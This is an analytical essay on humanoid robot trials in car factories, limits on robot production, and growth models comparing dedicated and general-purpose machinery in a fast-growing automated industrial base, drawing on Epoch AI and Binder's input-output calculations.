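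Wear may remain a problem for humanoid robots longer than their price does. Boston Dynamics designed its Atlas humanoid so a technician can replace any limb in under five minutes, according to The Decoder. This reduces downtime, but the owner still has to buy the new limb. If a pair of hands costs a fifth of the robot's price and lasts six months, the owner spends 40% of the robot's price on new hands every year.

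Supporters also expect a humanoid to need only new software for a new task, but the first trials only partly support this. Torka reports in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that when BMW moved its humanoids from loading sheet metal to sorting parts, it also switched to a new model with touch sensors and cameras in its hands. Training takes a lot of hardware too. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise in what it calls Optimus Academy, about as many humanoids as the world made in 2025. But Tesla can copy what those robots learn to every other Optimus, so the training for a task doesn't have to be repeated at each factory.

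### Trials in factories

Nearly all the evidence on humanoids at work comes from companies that make them or have ordered them:

| Robot | Place | Task | Stage reached in 2026 | Who supplied the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 | BMW, South Carolina | Loading sheet metal for welding | Finished after 11 months | Figure and BMW |
| Figure 03 | BMW, South Carolina | Putting parts in order | On trial | BMW, with reporters watching |
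| AEON | BMW, Leipzig | Assembling battery modules | Pilot project | BMW |
| Atlas | Hyundai, Georgia | Putting parts in order, lifting wheels | In training | Hyundai and Boston Dynamics |
| Optimus | Tesla, California | Practice tasks | First production robots built | Tesla |
| Walker S | Dongfeng Liuzhou, China | Carrying, sorting and delivering parts | In use | UBTech |

The first BMW trial is the best documented. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes how the robots placed three pieces of sheet metal on a welding fixture, to within five millimetres, before an ordinary robot arm welded them. The robots had 37 seconds to load the parts in each 84-second cycle. They ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, enough for 30,000 cars.

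These totals work out to an average of 72 parts an hour, or one full load every 150 seconds. The required cycle would give 129 parts an hour, so the robots averaged about 56% of the required pace. This average may understate how fast they worked, because they could have spent much of the time waiting for the line or running tests.

The trial also involved less operating time than 11 months of full shifts. One robot working five ten-hour shifts a week would complete the 1,250 hours in about six months, and Assembly Magazine reports that two robots took part.

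Figure aimed for its robots to load correctly in more than 99% of cycles each shift, with no human interventions. It published these targets but not the results. At 99%, a robot making 240 loads a shift would get two or three wrong. If a person took five minutes to fix each error, one person could look after about 50 robots. Figure reports that the forearm failed most often, and it redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

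That next model, Figure 03, now does sequencing at the same plant. It takes parts from large containers and arranges them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. A wheeled vehicle then takes the trolley to the line. Ulrich Wieland, who manages BMW's logistics there, told reporters in June 2026 that the robots were "still slower than humans" but advancing fast. His remark is more believable than most company statements about speed because BMW has little reason to belittle its own project.

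Ben Armstrong, who heads an industrial research centre at MIT, told The Star that humanoids are "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" and that there are often simpler and cheaper ways to automate parts sorting.

BMW is testing two humanoid robots in Leipzig on a harder kind of work. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) shows one assembling battery modules on the production floor. Critics quoted by DW call the technology expensive and unproven at scale.

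Boston Dynamics is taking longer to put Atlas to work. In October 2025 a research version of the robot sorted roof racks on its own at Hyundai's Georgia plant. The company then committed all of its 2026 Atlas robots to Google DeepMind and a Hyundai training centre (Boston Dynamics, 2026). The centre started pilot operations at the Georgia site in June. Trainers there guide the robots by remote control, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署 2.5 万台波士顿动力 Atlas 机器人，并建设年产能 3 万台的美国工厂*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From robot stunts to real work* describes researchers tracking every movement as the robots practise in a mock factory.

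Hyundai intends to use Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas, for sequencing from 2028 and for assembling parts by 2030. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026) reports that Hyundai plans to use about 25,000 Atlas robots. These plans are weaker evidence of the robots' value than an independent buyer's would be, because Hyundai has owned all of Boston Dynamics since July 2026, according to WardsAuto.

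Tesla announced in October 2026 that it had started making Optimus on a production line in Fremont, California, but didn't disclose how many it had made. According to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), the first robots go to the training programme before they do productive work in Tesla's own factories. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, and says that Tesla still has to improve their AI, reliability and working life. Musk's warnings are more informative than his targets, because Tesla reported a 43% fall in quarterly profit on the same day and so had good reason to point investors to a future product.

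The Chinese robot maker UBTech already has Walker robots moving parts at the carmaker Dongfeng Liuzhou, according to Geekweek's *Jeden robot co 10 minut. Chiny uruchomiły fabrykę, która produkuje je masowo*. *Представлен UBTech Walker S3* (2026) reports the company's claims that its newest model works eight-hour shifts, swaps batteries in about 30 seconds without stopping work, and cuts the time needed to fix faults by 76%. The 76% figure is hard to use without knowing how often the previous model broke down or how long its repairs took.

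### Limits on robot production

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. It doubts that this pace will last, because production started from very small numbers and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

The closest limit is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement that a joint needs. The humanoid in Epoch's calculation has six planetary reducers, used in joints that bear heavy loads, such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers of the required precision a year. Dividing supply by need gives the same limit for both:

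3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

This assumes that robot makers get the entire supply. A robot on wheels would need fewer planetary reducers, but its arms would still need cycloidal ones.

Musk's goal is to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That is just over a million a year, twice as many as the world's current supply of reducers would allow. Epoch counts roughly 50 actuators, the devices that move the joints, in each hand of the current Optimus, and thinks hands like these could triple the number of reducers per robot. But it expects the first large uses to be in logistics and light manufacturing, where simple grippers may be enough.

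Reducer suppliers can expand because reducers don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision that chips do. Epoch expects reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surged. Robot makers would also need new factories, which take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually start with output far below the planned level. The American company Agility Robotics makes an estimated 150 to 500 humanoids a year at its RoboFab factory, which has a stated target of 10,000.

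Epoch thinks that if capable robots caused a surge in demand at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. These estimates assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, without help from robots that build robots.

American factories could have trouble getting humanoid robots. The Federal Communications Commission banned imports of Chinese humanoids in July 2026, and American robot makers struggle to find actuators and sensors in the United States.

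Even at ten million a year, humanoids would be scarce. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced three people, a year's output would replace 30 million workers, or 1.5% of the two billion people who do physical work. Owners would therefore have a strong reason to save humanoids for the jobs hardest to redesign, and to use fixed arms and wheeled robots for the rest. Manufacturers already make about 570,000 robot arms a year.

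### Tesla's attempts to redesign assembly

Tesla has tried harder than most carmakers to design its factories around machines. It planned a highly automated line for the Model 3 at Fremont, but in early 2018 the line was making far fewer than the 5,000 cars a week the company had promised. Robots had trouble with soft or loose parts that people handle easily. One robot often failed to pick up the fibreglass mats it was supposed to lay on battery packs. When Tesla tested cars with and without the mats, it couldn't hear a difference, so it stopped fitting them.

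Tesla also tore out a complicated network of conveyors and gave more work to people, some of them on an extra assembly line in a tent beside the factory. In April 2018 Musk admitted that the company had automated too much and took the blame. Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June.

This is good evidence against automating every step of a new product at once with the robots of that time, but weaker evidence against redesigned factories in general. A robot with better vision might have handled the mats, while a humanoid with 2018 software would probably have dropped them too. A change to the product eventually removed the task.

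Tesla then focused more on changing the product. In 2020 it began casting the rear underbody of the Model Y in large pieces, which replaced about 70 smaller parts. Castings remove much of the work that Figure's robots did at BMW, because they leave fewer sheets to load onto a welding fixture. As at Toyota, though, a big change to the car requires a new mould.

In 2023 Tesla announced plans for a new assembly method called the "unboxed" process. On a normal line, people and robots reach into a closed car body through the door openings, and only a few can fit around it at a time. In the unboxed process, they finish the front, rear, sides and floor separately, while each section is still open, and then join them. Tesla predicted that this would halve production costs and make the factory 40% smaller.

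Tesla chose the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, as the first product for the process, and by October 2026 it had added Cybercabs to its taxi fleet in Austin. This suggests the design is workable, but the savings are still Tesla's own forecast.

### Plants with few or no people

Hyundai's Georgia plant, which opened in 2024, is a better test of what a new car factory can do with existing robots. It has more than 300 robots in general assembly, where most plants might have 30 (Hansen, 2026, *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything*). Still, 500 people work among them. Some supervise the machines from tablets, while others work seat belts into position or make sure buttons snap into place.

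Even with ten times the usual number of robots, people still did many of the jobs that need fine touch. Hyundai may also have had less reason than other owners to automate those jobs. It promised to employ 8,100 people at the site by 2031 as part of an incentive deal worth an estimated $2.1 billion, and its managers have an interest in saying that people will always have a place there.

Some companies claim to run factories with nobody on the floor. Fanuc's robots in Japan reportedly build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision, and the electronics company Xiaomi says it has fully automated the key processes at a phone factory in Beijing. People may still deliver materials, repair machines or prepare the next product at these factories. Both factories also make fairly small products in large numbers to a standard design. Furnaces and large presses are much less suited to this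 kind of automation.

UBTech's new factory, which can make more than 10,000 robots a year, is closer to a self-expanding base because its robots help to build more robots. But their role is limited. According to Fronda's *Fabryka przyszłości już działa*, humanoids and driverless vehicles deliver components and move materials, while final assembly uses collaborative arms, remotely controlled manipulators and rotating workstations. Fronda is a general news site and not a strong source on manufacturing. Still, UBTech would have good reason to publicize humanoids that could assemble one another, so this division of work suggests that other machines are better at assembly for now.

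### Old plants, copied plants and new designs

The humanoid trials mostly cover picking up rigid parts, putting them in order and carrying them short distances. The automated plants cover welding, transport, fitting heavy parts, and assembling small products in huge numbers. Neither provides much evidence about installing soft parts such as wiring, repairing broken machines, or assembling equipment that a factory makes only a few of, such as furnaces and machine tools. A self-expanding base would need a lot of this work.

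Humanoids look like a temporary solution for the tasks in the trials. Designers of a new plant can have parts packed so that a fixed arm can pick them up, or have suppliers send them in the right order. A fast-growing industrial base would soon consist mostly of new plants.

But owners may build new plants by copying existing ones, which is quicker and less risky than designing a factory from scratch. The copies would have the same shelves, carts and hand-operated machines. If a redesign took two years and the industrial base doubled every year, owners would build three copies of each old plant before the first redesigned one opened. During this temporary period, there could be several times as many jobs designed for a human body as there are today, provided that manufacturers could make enough humanoids to fill them.

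Repair is the job most likely to keep general-purpose robots in redesigned plants. Breakdowns vary, and each kind may be too rare to justify its own machine. A repair robot needs good hands and good vision, but on a flat floor it could have wheels instead of legs. Operators in the automated machining cells described in reply to Feynman spent 6% to 25% of a shift on cutters and part sizes. A robot that worked as fast as they did could look after four to 16 such cells.

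## Which mix gives the shortest doubling time when designs keep changing

Almost any factory would keep some general-purpose robots for repair work. For the rest of the equipment, the choice between dedicated and general-purpose machinery depends on how much more a dedicated line produces per dollar and how much growth is lost each time the design changes. A small model can illustrate this trade-off, but its figures are not measurements from factories.

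### Growth with repeated design changes

The formula for retooling losses gives the average growth rate of a base whose designs change every L years:

g = [p(L − t) + ln(1 − f)] / L.

As before, p is capital productivity, t is the length of each stoppage, and f is the share of capital scrapped. The formula leaves out ordinary wear and assumes that all plants change designs on the same day.

Suppose one base consists of dedicated lines. They make twice their own value in a year, stop for 0.1 years (about five weeks) at each design change, and lose half their value. Another base consists of general-purpose machines, which make their own value once a year, stop for a week, and lose 5%. The two growth rates are

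dedicated: g = 2 − 0.893/L

general-purpose: g = 1 − 0.071/L.

| Design life | Dedicated lines, doubling time | General-purpose machines, doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 39 months | 9.7 months |
| 1 year | 7.5 months | 9.0 months |
| 2 years | 5.4 months | 8.6 months |
| 5 years | 4.6 months | 8.4 months |

The frequency of design changes has little effect on the general-purpose base's doubling time. The dedicated base doubles much faster than the general-purpose base when designs last two years, but much more slowly when they last six months. It shrinks if designs last less than about five months.

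The two bases grow equally fast when L is 0.82 years, or about ten months. This figure is the extra loss at each change (0.893 − 0.071) divided by the extra growth per year between changes (2 − 1). It has the same form as the break-even volume, with the loss at each redesign in place of the line's extra upfront cost. Changing one assumption at a time moves it a long way:

| Assumption changed | Design life at which the two tie |
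|---|---|
| None | 0.82 years |
| Dedicated lines make 1.2 times their value a year, not twice | 3.7 years |
| Dedicated lines make 1.5 times their value a year | 1.5 years |
| Dedicated lines make 10 times their value a year | 0.18 years |
| A design change scraps 20% of a dedicated line, not half | 0.35 years |

Even with Drexler's thousandfold advantage, the break-even time between design changes would not fall below 0.1 years, because the line stops for that long at each change. Making more of the line reusable helps about as much as making it much faster.

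In this model, which economists call an AK model, output is proportional to capital, so twice as many factories make twice as much. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a Foundation for American Innovation essay critical of such forecasts, explains that growth in the model can continue at a steady rate indefinitely because it leaves out diminishing returns. The assumption is reasonable while a base copies its mines, power stations and robots along with its factories, but less so once it has used up the best ores and sites. If both kinds of capital became half as productive, the tie would move from 0.82 to 1.46 years, because the base would need twice as long to replace what it scrapped. Diminishing returns would therefore favour general-purpose machines.

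### Old lines in a growing base

A growing base doesn't have to change all its plants at once, because it can leave the old lines running. How much this helps depends on the age of the capital. If the stock grows at rate g, L years ago it was e^(−gL) times its present size. At most that share of today's capital can be older than L years, and the actual share is smaller because some of the old machines have worn out.

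| Age of capital | Largest possible share if capital grows 3% a year | Largest possible share if capital doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 year | 97% | 50% |
| More than 3 years | 91% | 12.5% |
| More than 5 years | 86% | 3% |
| More than 10 years | 74% | 0.1% |

If an industrial base doubles every year, a design that engineers replaced three years ago affects at most an eighth of the capital, even if nobody has converted any old production lines.

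Suppose each dedicated line starts with a fresh design, makes it for the whole design life, and is then worth nothing. The growth rate solves

g = p(1 − e^(−gL)),

where the term in brackets is the share of everything the base has ever built that is still in use. With p = 2 and a design life of one year, the base doubles every 5.2 months. When all plants changed at once, it took 7.5 months, although the lines then kept half their value. The difference is that each line now works for a full year, whereas a sudden change also hits lines that opened the week before. The tie with general-purpose machines falls from about ten months to about eight.

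However, the base can grow only if its lines work long enough to make more than their own value. A line that makes twice its value in a year but works for only six months makes exactly its own value, which is only enough to replace it.

Not every line can start with a fresh design, because a growing base keeps adding capacity while a design is in production. Planners then need to know how much time a design must have left to justify another dedicated line. The answer is simplest in doublings. Output that arrives one doubling from now is worth half as much as output today. Suppose a dedicated line makes r times as much as general-purpose machines of the same price. It has n doublings left before it becomes worthless, while the general-purpose machines last forever. The line is the better purchase if

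r(1 − 2^(−n)) > 1.

| Output of the line relative to general-purpose machines of the same price | Design life needed, in doublings | Design life needed if the base doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.6 | 31 months |
| 1.5 times | 1.6 | 19 months |
| 2 times | 1 | 12 months |
| 4 times | 0.42 | 5 months |
| 10 times | 0.15 | 2 months |

In the earlier comparisons of real equipment, the ratio ranged from about 1.6, for fast and slow circuit-board lines, to about 20, for a nut-loading station priced without its conveyor and controls. The lowest ratio would require a design life of 17 months, and the highest would require less than one month.

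Faster growth favors dedicated lines if design lives stay the same. When the base doubles every three years, a design that lasts three years lasts for one doubling, so a dedicated line must make twice as much as general-purpose machines to be worth buying. When the base doubles every year, the same design lasts for three doublings, and the line needs to make only 14% more. But if designs change because engineers learn from each doubling of production, design lives shorten as growth speeds up, and this benefit disappears.

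Automated research could make designs change even faster. The economists Trammell and Korinek separate automated production, which lets machines copy themselves, from automated research, which lets them improve themselves. They find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it on its own. Dedicated lines would do best in a base that had automated its factories but still developed new products slowly.

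### The wait before a machine starts work

All these calculations assume that new equipment works as soon as the base has paid for it. If it starts after a lag of w years, today's new capital comes from the output of w years ago, when the base was smaller. The growth rate then solves

g = p × e^(−gw).

| Capital productivity | Lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 2.00 | 4.2 months |
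| 2 | 6 months | 1.13 | 7.3 months |
| 2 | 1 year | 0.85 | 9.8 months |
| 1 | None | 1.00 | 8.3 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 0.82 | 10.2 months |

A dedicated base with a one-year wait for equipment grows only slightly faster than a general-purpose base with a three-month wait, even though its machines produce twice as much. Binder, who uses the same equation, notes that when the lag is at least as long as the doubling time, growth increases only logarithmically with capital productivity. With a one-year lag, raising productivity from 1 to 1,000 multiplies the growth rate by only about nine.

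Special machinery seems to take longer to arrive. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives lead times ranging from weeks for standard machinery to more than a year for specialized items. These figures probably overstate the difference for a planned base, because lead times include the queue at the supplier. Binder puts the fabrication of a large power transformer at about three months, while customers wait years for one. Builders also spread their spending, so the average dollar in a one-year project is spent only about six months before completion. At a six-month lag, the dedicated base in the table is clearly ahead, with a doubling time of 7.3 months.

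Waiting does more harm when the design has to be final before work on the line can start. If a design lasts one year after it is final and the line takes six months to build, only six months of production remain. At p = 2, the line produces just its own value in that time. But a factory can order machining centres and robots before it knows exactly what they will make, and engineers can write the programs while the machines are on their way.

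A long lag matters less if it affects only a small part of the capital. Some readers of Binder's series expected chip plants to slow the growth of the whole industrial base, because they are complicated and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, so planners could compensate for the delay by expanding chip production more. One reader was not convinced that money alone could expand such a complex industry that quickly, and Binder said he had not investigated the question in detail.

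### Binder's input-output calculations

A lathe maker needs steel, a steelworks needs power, and a power station needs machinery. A single figure for capital productivity doesn't show these connections, but Binder's calculations include them. He starts with the American input-output tables for 2017, using 398 industries. He then adds data on the industries' equipment and buildings and on how fast each kind wears out, and creates two more industries, one for robots and one for computing, to replace the workers.

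Let x be the list of all industries' yearly outputs. Table A gives the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, table B the capital it needs, and table D the capital it wears out. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, output has to cover those three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Many growth rates g are possible if the industries have the wrong relative sizes and some of their output goes to waste. The largest is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, and only one set of relative sizes can sustain it. For a single industry in which a dollar of output uses 55 cents of materials and services, wears out 5 cents of capital, and needs 50 cents of capital in total, the equation gives g = (1 − 0.55 − 0.05) / 0.50 = 0.8 per year.

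Binder calculates the rate for the American economy at four levels of utilization. At the "emergency" level, all plants run day and night as in a wartime mobilization, with realistic stops for maintenance and tool changes.

| Growth rate per year | Current operation | Full capacity on existing shifts | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
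| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy as well | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With delays in construction and delivery as well | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With part of the output going to consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

At a growth rate of 0.79 the economy doubles in a little over ten months, and at 0.59 it doubles in 14. The columns differ by more than most of the rows do, so keeping machines busy is at least as important as making them cheaper. Replacing fossil fuels has a bigger effect than most choices of machinery. It lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, which Binder accepts is too little storage.

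The results are also more sensitive to the price of robots than Binder's essay suggests. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, making robot bodies ten times as expensive and requiring ten times as much computing lowers the growth rate under emergency operation from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to 18. A base that uses expensive humanoids for everything would therefore grow noticeably more slowly.

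In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would be 17.1% of output, up from 1.1% today, and primary metals would be 6.7%, up from 0.6%. These shares are calculated at present prices, which would change. Even if total output were no larger than today's, machinery makers would produce about 16 times as much as they do now, so many machine parts that factories currently make in batches could fill a dedicated line.

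Reaching that economy takes longer than one doubling time. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, machinery and metals double within months because they start small, but electricity takes 2.4 years under emergency operation. Delays of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment lengthen this to about four years. With half of output reinvested and a uniform six-month delay, the first doubling of electricity takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3 years.

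Binder also tests whether the transition would be faster if planners could take apart buildings and equipment that the new economy doesn't need and use the pieces elsewhere. Even if they recovered an unrealistically high share of the value, this would save a few months at most, because people still need the products of most existing factories and much of the surplus capital is housing. The result weakens one argument for general-purpose machinery, that it would let today's plants change over quickly. But the test covers the reuse of a whole economy's capital at the start, and it doesn't measure how much a machining centre gains by staying useful through five later designs.

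Vasco Grilo, who posted Forethought's interview with Binder on a discussion forum, comments that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

### Cheaper, shorter-lived and older kinds of equipment

American factories in 2017 used methods that suited expensive workers and low interest rates. Binder raises his estimate of the growth rate to between 1 and 2 per year, a doubling time of four to eight months, when he lets the methods change using only technology that exists or once existed.

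One of the changes is to build cheaper equipment that doesn't last, since durability is worth little in a fast-growing base. Suppose one machine costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years, while another makes the same product at the same speed but costs $60,000 and lasts three years. In a base that doubles every year, the cheap machine's output is worth 87.5% as much as the durable one's, for 60% of the price, so each dollar spent on it buys 46% more output by value. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar would instead buy more than three times as much if spent on the durable machine.

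The other changes remove equipment and services that only people need, bring average plants closer to the standard of the best, and use more labour with less equipment, since robots and computers would cost about 8% of a human wage. The growth rates below assume emergency operation and delays as short as industry has shown to be possible:

| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
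| Those of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without capital and services for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| With better management, short-lived capital and more robot labour as well | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| The cheapest methods since 1947 for all comparable goods, with better management, short-lived capital, and nothing for human workers | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

The last row comes from the finding that the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017, if its labour had been free. In the decades between, manufacturers bought more and more equipment to save labour, which raised output per worker but also the capital used per ton of product. Binder's example is that if robots are cheap, an old steel mill that employs 50 people and has little equipment is a better way to make steel than a modern one that employs five and has a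 great deal.

To find the best combination, a computer program selects a method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for each of 97 comparable goods. It can't combine the best features of every period, because a smelter from 1972 has to come with the construction firms and suppliers of 1972. The program mostly selects methods from the oldest tables for heavy industrial materials and methods from 1987 for machinery.

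These estimates vary a lot in reliability. Nobody disputes that an automated plant can do without offices, and Binder is most confident about removing them. He can compare tons of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, but for most machinery he has only inflation-adjusted sales, which may miss improvements in quality between 1987 and 2017. The upper limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become are guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements.

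### How far these results count against specialized machinery

The preference for old, labour-intensive methods seems to favour robots over dedicated machines, and so does the labour calculation. In Binder's central case, half of the industries cut their process equipment per unit of output by more than half, and half more than double the robots and computers that replace workers. But Binder applies estimates from small wage changes to a fall of more than 90%.

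More importantly, Binder's data don't separate special-purpose from general-purpose equipment. The capital statistics have about 60 types of asset, and one of them, metalworking machinery, covers both a lathe that can make anything round and a transfer line that makes only one engine block. A calculation that reduces process equipment reduces both. The age of equipment doesn't show how specialized it is either, since a blast furnace from 1947 was as specialized as a modern one. Binder's results therefore count against equipment that costs a lot and mainly saves labour. That includes some dedicated lines, but not a cheap fixture that lets a robot work twice as fast.

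Building capital to be short-lived strengthens the case for dedicated machinery, because less is lost when a machine becomes obsolete early. But machinery accounts for only a small part of the gain Binder finds from short-lived capital. About half comes from cheaper factories, offices and other structures.

Binder's calculations are also limited because they leave out the savings from producing in larger volumes, which are the main reason to build a dedicated line. He acknowledges this omission in his essay. The calculations also assume that designs stay fixed. The wear rates include some past obsolescence, because owners retired many of the machines in the data when something better appeared, but designs might change much faster in an industrial base run by AI.

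Rough corrections suggest how large each omission could be. Equipment and buildings make up about equal shares of the capital in the fastest-growing economy. If dedicated lines could replace a quarter of the equipment and needed half as much capital for the same output, total capital would fall by about 6%, and the growth rate would rise from 0.79 to 0.84. If they could replace all of the equipment, the growth rate would rise to 1.05. A redesign every two years that scrapped a fifth of all equipment would lower the rate to about 0.74, and a yearly redesign would lower it to about 0.68. Gains and losses of this size could cancel out, so the result depends on which products get the dedicated lines.

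### Dedicated lines for stable parts and general-purpose machines for the rest

A base can keep a robot's bearings, screws and motors the same for years while engineers revise its hands, just as Ford kept its V-8 while the cars around it changed. Suppose a base makes equipment in which half the value is in stable parts, whose designs last five years, and half is in parts that change every six months. This model uses the first model's figures for dedicated and general-purpose machinery, but different parts change at different times.

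| Equipment for stable parts | Equipment for changing parts | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Dedicated | 8.9 months |
| General-purpose | General-purpose | 9.0 months |
| Dedicated | General-purpose | 7.1 months |
| General-purpose | Dedicated | 12.1 months |

An all-dedicated base and an all-general one are almost equally fast, and the right mix is about a fifth faster than either. The wrong mix is the slowest of all, even though it contains as many kinds of equipment. Variety in machinery helps a base only if its planners can predict which designs will last.

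The mixed base's advantage depends on keeping changes in one part from spreading to others. If a new hand needs a different wrist, and the wrist needs a different motor, the motor line has to change too. If this happened often enough to cut the life of the stable parts from five years to one, the mixed base's doubling time would rise to 8.8 months and most of its advantage would be gone.

Standard interfaces limit such changes. Once designers fix the bolt pattern, shaft size, voltage and data signals between wrist and hand, either side can change without affecting the other. Standard pallets and tool holders likewise let a new station replace an old one on the factory floor. However, a joint that has to fit many future hands will be heavier or stronger than today's hand needs. If this raised the cost of all equipment by 10%, the mixed base would double every 7.9 months, still faster than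 either pure type. The advantage would disappear at an increase of about 23%.

An interface can also become obsolete. If a better hand needs more power than the standard connector can carry, designers have to either accept a worse hand or change everything that uses the connector. They can allow some spare capacity, but they can't foresee every need, so the plan needs to give even stable parts a limited design life.

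General-purpose machines are also well suited to toolmaking, as at Toyota's mould plant. Dedicated lines can't restart until their tooling is ready, so extra toolmaking capacity may be worth having even if it is often idle. Suppose a base of dedicated lines with p = 2 waits six months for new equipment and doubles every 7.3 months. If more toolrooms halved the wait but added 10% to the base's capital, the base would double every 6.3 months.

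General-purpose machines can also make the first units of a part that may later get its own line. Production starts as soon as the programs and fixtures are ready, and engineers correct the part's faults while changes still cost little. The base then builds a line if the line would make twice as much per dollar as the general-purpose machines and the design seems likely to last at least one more doubling after the line could open. The machines move to the next new part. Late in the design's life, general-purpose machines can meet any extra demand, because another line would not have time to earn back its cost.
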